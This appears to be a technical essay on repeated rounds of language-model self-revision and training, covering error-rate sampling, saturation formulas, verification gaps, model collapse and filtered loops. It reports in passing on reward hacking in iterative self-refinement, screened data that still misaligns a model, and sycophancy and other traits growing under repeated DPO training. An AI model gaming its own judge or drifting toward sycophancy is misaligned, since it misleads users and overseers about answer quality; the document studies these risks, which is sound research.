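Checking for serious errors takes a much larger sample, because rare ones may not appear at all. If 1% of revisions contain a serious error, a reader has a 5% chance of finding none in 300. A clean sample of 300 is therefore compatible with an error rate of about 1%, or 1,000 serious errors in a training set of 100,000. The upper limit on the rate after a clean sample is about 3 divided by the number of revisions read, so lowering it to 0.1% means reading 3,000. Even then, a clean sample doesn't guarantee a safe model. *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research* (Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues, 2026) showed that data can pass screening and still misalign a model.

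## Repeating the process over many rounds

After one round of training on revisions, a developer can have the new model write and revise more drafts, then train it on those revisions. Asking a model to revise one answer several times changes the answer but not the model. Repeated training changes the drafts, the reviser and often the filter.

Repeated self-revision can go wrong even without training. In *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (2024), GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrote essays and judged the results. Its scores levelled off, but human readers scored the last version lower than earlier ones. A model judging the essays from outside the loop gave scores similar to the human ones, so using a model as the judge does not by itself explain the problem. Repeated training on such revisions could build the mistake into the model's parameters.

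### Saturation and compounding

Suppose that a share p of the drafts is bad, and the reviser has a repair rate r and a damage rate d. If the trained model copies the average quality of the revisions, the share of bad drafts in the next round is

p_next = p(1 − r) + (1 − p)d

With a repair rate of 60% and a damage rate of 5%, the share falls from 40% to 19%, 11.7%, 9.1% and 8.2%. It settles where p_next equals p, at d/(r + d), or 7.7%. This is the break-even share from the single-round calculation. After n rounds,

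p_n − limit = (1 − r − d)ⁿ × (p₀ − limit)

so each round removes 65% of the remaining distance to the limit. The first round improves the answers by 21 points, the second by 7 and the fourth by less than 1. Two rounds give about 88% of all the improvement that the loop can ever produce. A model that starts below the limit gets worse. If 2% of its drafts are bad, the share rises to 5.7%, then 7.0%, and eventually 7.7%.

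All this assumes that the repair and damage rates stay constant, but the reviser changes as the model trains. If it learns an error from its own revisions, it may start adding that error to drafts that don't contain it. The table compares a constant damage rate with one that doubles every round, keeping the repair rate at 60% in both cases.

| Round | Bad answers, damage rate constant at 5% | Doubling damage rate | Bad answers, damage rate doubling |
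|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 40.0% | – | 40.0% |
| 1 | 19.0% | 5% | 19.0% |
| 2 | 11.7% | 10% | 15.7% |
| 3 | 9.1% | 20% | 23.1% |
| 4 | 8.2% | 40% | 40.0% |

Improvement levels off with the constant rate, while with the doubling rate errors compound until the model is back where it started. Both loops still improve the model in the second round, so a developer who tested only two rounds could easily miss the difference.

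The repair rate may also fall, since the easiest mistakes are fixed first. If it drops to 20% once 11.7% of the answers are bad, the break-even share rises to 20%. The next round then makes the answers worse overall, even though the damage rate hasn't changed.

### The generation-verification gap

Song and colleagues call the gap in their formula the generation-verification gap, because it shows how much a model can gain by checking its own answers. To measure it, they drew 128 answers to each question, had the same model check each answer once, and compared the ones it rated well with the full set.

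The gap depends heavily on the task. On trivia questions, it was below 1 point for Qwen-2 models of every size, although the largest answered 41% of the questions correctly. On small sudoku puzzles, where checking a solution should be much easier than finding one, only the largest models had a useful gap. Qwen-2 72B solved 8.8% of the puzzles, and about 26% of the solutions it kept were right.

Song and colleagues then repeated the cycle on GSM8K with Qwen-1.5 models of 7 to 72 billion parameters, training each model on the answers it had accepted. The gap shrank almost to zero within two or three rounds, at a similar rate for all sizes. When a model judged an answer by the probability it gave to the word "Correct", without reasoning first, the gap closed after one round. Some of the early improvement came from learning the required answer format, which made the 7B and 14B models more accurate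 after one round than the answers they had selected.

It isn't obvious that the gap should close. The earlier filter accepts 90% of good answers and 30% of bad ones, which triples the odds of a good answer. If those rates stayed the same and the model copied the accepted answers perfectly, the share of good answers would rise from 60% to 82%, 93% and 98% over three rounds and keep approaching 100%.

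But suppose the filter always accepts the same 30% of bad answers and rejects the same 10% of good ones. After one round, the model writes only answers that the filter accepts. The filter then rejects nothing in the second round, and the share of good answers stays at 82%. Real judges probably fall between these two cases, which would explain why a gap can take two or three rounds to close.

The models' answers also became less varied over the rounds. The models became more likely to solve a problem within a few attempts, but less likely to solve it at all when given many. Song and colleagues suggest that the models failed to recognise some rare correct answers, so training moved them towards wrong answers.

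### Sharpening

Huang, Block and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Improvement in Language Models*, a different team from the one that tested self-correction on GSM8K, ask how a model can improve at all without outside information. Their answer is that a model may already contain knowledge that it can't easily use. It is easy to calculate the probability that a model gives to a finished answer, but finding the most probable of all possible answers can be extremely hard. Training can move the model towards answers that it scores highly but seldom writes. They call this sharpening, and one version aims for

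new p(y | x) ∝ p(y | x) × exp(score of y / β)

where a smaller β sharpens more. The simplest score is the log-probability that the model gives to the whole answer. With β = 1, each probability is then squared and rescaled. If one answer was three times as likely as another, it becomes nine times as likely. If the new model supplies the scores for a second round, the ratio becomes 81 to 1. The model grows more certain whether or not the likelier answer is right.

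In tests with seven models on six tasks, Huang and colleagues sampled 50 answers per question and kept the most probable one. This was often more accurate than always choosing the most likely next token. On maths problems, correct answers from the small model Phi-3.5-Mini were noticeably more probable than incorrect ones. In some of the tests, the researchers also fine-tuned the model on the selected answers, which improved its accuracy too.

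Sharpening needs what the researchers call coverage, meaning that the model already gives good answers a reasonable probability. If it writes a good answer once in 1,000 attempts, a sample of 50 will include one only about 5% of the time, and fine-tuning on selected samples can't use an answer that never appears. The researchers prove that reinforcement learning with deliberate exploration can get around this requirement.

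The useful gap between recognising facts and recalling them can reopen. Davidson and colleagues then trained their models on facts unrelated to the invented ones. Recall of the invented facts collapsed, while recognition declined more slowly and levelled off higher. A later round might use the surviving recognition to restore the lost recall, but this would not add new knowledge.

### Model collapse and retained data

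The best-known warning about repeated training comes from experiments with no reviser or filter. In *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, on Wikipedia text. This lowered the model's perplexity on real text from 115 to 34. Perplexity is the exponential of the average −log p per token, where p is the probability the model assigned to that token. A perplexity of 34 means the model's predictions are about as uncertain as a choice among 34 equally likely tokens.

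The model then read each block of 64 tokens in the training text and wrote the next 64. This produced an artificial dataset as large as the original, which the researchers used to train the next model, and they repeated the process with each new model. When they kept none of the real text, later models' perplexity rose by 20 to 28 points, meaning they predicted text less well. Given a prompt about medieval church towers, the fifth-generation model wrote about something that had been translated into more than 100 languages. In another set of runs, the researchers kept a random 10% of the real text in every round, and the models got only slightly worse.

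Shumailov and colleagues call this decline model collapse. It happens mainly because a finite sample can miss rare things. If a kind of sentence makes up one in 1,000 examples, a sample of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing none. If it contains none, the next model has no example to learn from, and the loss tends to be permanent. Limits on what a model can represent, and on how well training fits it to the data, also add errors.

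This experiment had no step meant to improve the text, so it is weak evidence about whether revisions get better or worse. It is more relevant to variety, because a loop of revisions could raise average quality and still lose unusual answers in the same way.

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (*Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, 2024) objected that most such experiments throw away the old data each round. They trained small language models from scratch on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories, and had each model write a new dataset of the same size. When the new stories replaced the old ones, error on the original kind of story rose with every round. When they added the new stories to all the earlier ones, error stayed the same or fell.

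They explain the difference with linear regression. If each round replaces the data, the error grows in proportion to the number of rounds. If data accumulate, the new noise in each round counts for less, and the error is at most proportional to

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/n²

which never exceeds about 1.64. After ten rounds, the error is ten times its first-round value with replacement and at most 1.55 times with accumulation. Simply having more data isn't enough. If each round uses a larger but entirely synthetic dataset, the error grows more slowly but still without limit.

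Accumulation worked less well for a model that generated faces. Its error rose slowly even though the training set still included the original photographs, and details such as glasses disappeared.

Other researchers doubt that keeping old data is enough. *A Closer Look at Model Collapse* (2025) cites a result in which collapse persisted when training mixed real and synthetic data, and suggests that each round may need fresh real data. Part of the disagreement is about what counts as avoiding collapse. In their mathematical analysis, Gerstgrasser and colleagues count collapse as avoided if the error stays below some limit, even if the model ends up worse than one trained on real data alone. Similarly, *When and How Human Curation Backfires* (2026) proves that, under certain conditions, a large enough share of real data in every round makes a loop converge to a single stable point, but that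 point isn't necessarily a good one.

Keeping old revisions also has a drawback that keeping human-written text doesn't, because earlier revisions are worse than later ones. In the example with constant rates, 19%, 11.7% and 9.1% of the revisions from the first three rounds are bad. Pooling them equally gives 13.2% bad answers, so a developer would do better to preserve variety with good human-written examples.

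### Where filtered loops settle

Filtering changes what the model converges to. Yi and colleagues prove that, in linear regression, the model converges over many filtered rounds to the filter's own estimate, which they call its knowledge centre. A stricter filter makes the model converge faster, but to the same estimate.

Suppose a judge scores the film at 9, when its true score is 8 and the revisions average 6.5. If each round moves the model's average halfway towards the judge's score, the average rises from 6.5 to 7.75, 8.4 and 8.7, and eventually approaches 9. The error falls from 1.5 points to 0.25 in the first round, then grows towards 1. The model still ends up more accurate than it started, but less accurate than it was after one round. If the judge scored the film at 5, the model would get worse from the first round.

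Yi and colleagues saw similar behaviour in an image generator trained on only 500 handwritten digits. In each round, a filter kept the most realistic 10% of the generator's new images for each digit. The best version after 40 rounds scored 21.2 on a measure of distance from real images, close to the 17.6 of a generator trained on 60,000 real ones. The filter had access to far more real images than the generator, so most of the improvement presumably came from that extra information. With weaker filters, the generator stopped improving earlier or got worse, and without a filter the images deteriorated badly.

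They also trained a small language model to summarise news articles, and used a filter that kept the 12.5% of the model's summaries that best matched human-written ones. Over 15 rounds, the model's scores rose at first and then levelled off. Without filtering, the scores fluctuated around their starting level, so an unfiltered loop doesn't always collapse within 15 rounds.

A filter's blind spots are harder to remove than its random mistakes. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) simulates a checker that accepts every answer in one region of the inputs and checks reliably elsewhere. In one version of the loop, a teacher corrected every answer the checker rejected, but errors in the blind region never reached the teacher because the checker accepted them. After eight rounds, this loop had a lower error floor than one based on self-training, but only a perfect checker brought the error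 to zero. The checker's estimate of the error rate can't reveal the problem because it counts every answer in the blind region as correct.

### Whether habits grow

A habit could also become stronger each time a model learns from its own output. Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*. They gave models one of seven traits, such as sycophancy, contempt for humanity or superstitious optimism, then repeatedly generated data from the latest model and used it to fine-tune a fresh copy of the original.

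The traits mostly held steady or faded. With enough data, one trait lasted at least 20 rounds without growing stronger. In experiments where the models wrote documents instead of chat answers, a trait grew by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in only 12 of 270 runs. Growth also depended on small details. For example, superstitious optimism increased when the first training set had 24 examples but faded almost completely when it had 26. When traits grew, the text usually became less coherent, and one model ended up writing almost nothing but emojis.

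DPO gave a different result. Roe and colleagues used the latest model's answers as the chosen ones and the original model's answers as the rejected ones. Some traits reliably grew stronger when each round continued training the latest model, but restarting from the original model each time mostly prevented this. Draft–revision pairs probably carry the same risk, because they also reward a model for moving further in one direction.

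These models didn't revise their answers, and a reviser can strengthen a habit each round. If each revision makes an answer 10% longer and the model learns to match that length, its answers will be 61% longer after five rounds. The effect isn't limited to length, since Africa and Mani's sycophantic models became more sycophantic after training on revisions.

### Gains from round to round

Few experiments have repeated self-revision for more than three rounds. Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2025) came closest to the full process in *ARIES*. They first trained Llama-3.1-8B to improve weak answers, because small models without such training often made their answers worse. In each round, the model answered new prompts and revised each answer several times. The researchers then formed preference pairs with a reward model or by assuming that the last revision was better than the first answer.

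On AlpacaEval 2, a judge model compared the model's answers with GPT-4's. After one round of training, the model's first answers won 32.7% of comparisons and its revised answers won 50.2%. After two rounds, the figures were 45.0% and 62.3%. Revision still added about 17 points, so it was still producing improvements the model could learn from. The first answers after the second round were worse than the revised answers after the first, as one would expect if the model was learning to copy its revisions imperfectly.

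Loops in which a model judges its own answers seem to stop improving earlier. *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) found that a model got better at both answering and judging over three rounds, but tested only one setting and no further rounds. In *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024), two self-judging methods did worse in the third round than in the second. The researchers suspect that reusing the same prompts was partly to blame.

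Loops with an exact check can go further. In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Qwen3-14B wrote complete video game projects, and the researchers kept only those that a game engine could launch without errors. In each round, they combined the kept projects with the original 111 human-supplied examples and trained again from the base model. The table shows how often projects launched for unfamiliar kinds of game, alongside win rates from two of the other loops.

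| Loop | Who or what judged the answers | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *The Verifier is the Curriculum* | Game engine | 8.8% | 13.6% | 30.9% | 42.2% |
| Zeng and colleagues, first answers | Reward model, or a rule favouring the last revision | – | 32.7% | 45.0% | – |
| *Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards*, Llama-3 with model as judge | The model itself | – | 20.3% | 21.8% | 16.9% |

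The game loop gained more in its second and third rounds than in its first, whereas with constant repair and damage rates the later gains would have been smaller. Each new model produced working projects for more of the training tasks (48, then 77, then 101 of 111), so later rounds had examples that earlier ones lacked. The quality of the examples also mattered. When the researchers used the same number of examples as in the first round but took them from a later model, the launch rate was 22.4% instead of 13.6%.

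Variety didn't decrease in this experiment. The share of test tasks with at least one working project in 32 attempts rose from 84% to 100%. A project can launch without being a good game, but a separate judge also found that the number of projects that both launched and matched their descriptions rose from 5.0 to 14.4 per 100.

Even with an exact check, a model can stop improving after a few rounds. *ImProver 2* (2026) trained a model to rewrite formal mathematical proofs, for example to make them shorter, using its own filtered rewrites. Most of the gains came within two or three rounds, after which performance levelled off or fell. The researchers think the model had by then learned the most common and useful ways to rewrite a proof. Improvement in Cheng and colleagues' instruction-following loop also slowed after the first round.

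### What lets a loop continue

Repeated rounds of self-revision and training need new information to improve a model beyond what it can already recognise as good. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, concludes that how far a model can improve this way depends on how its answers are checked. It ranks running code and checking proofs highest, trained judges lower, and the model's own judgement of its work lowest.

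In the second phase of Self-Distillation Zero, He and colleagues kept the reviser frozen while the model learned from it, and progress on maths problems stopped after about 400 training steps. When they replaced the reviser with the improved model and continued training, accuracy rose by at least 3 more points, with no sign of levelling off by the end. The reviser had correct verdicts on the drafts throughout, based on an answer key, so the result doesn't show that renewing a reviser helps on tasks where it has to judge the drafts itself. He and colleagues leave those tasks as an open problem.

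New prompts can help even without an answer key, because they give the model more chances to recognise an answer better than its first one. But they can't correct a mistake that the model makes both when writing and when judging. Correcting those mistakes requires a test that the model can't influence or a person who knows better. That person should check accepted revisions as well as rejected ones, because the judge doesn't reject revisions for errors it can't detect.

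Human checks also show when to stop, but gains are much harder to measure in later rounds than in early ones. In the example with constant rates, 200 revisions are plenty to detect the first round's gain of 21 points. In the fourth round, the reviser repairs 5.4% of all answers and spoils 4.5%, a net gain of 0.9 points. Someone would have to check about 5,000 revisions for that gain to be twice its standard error.
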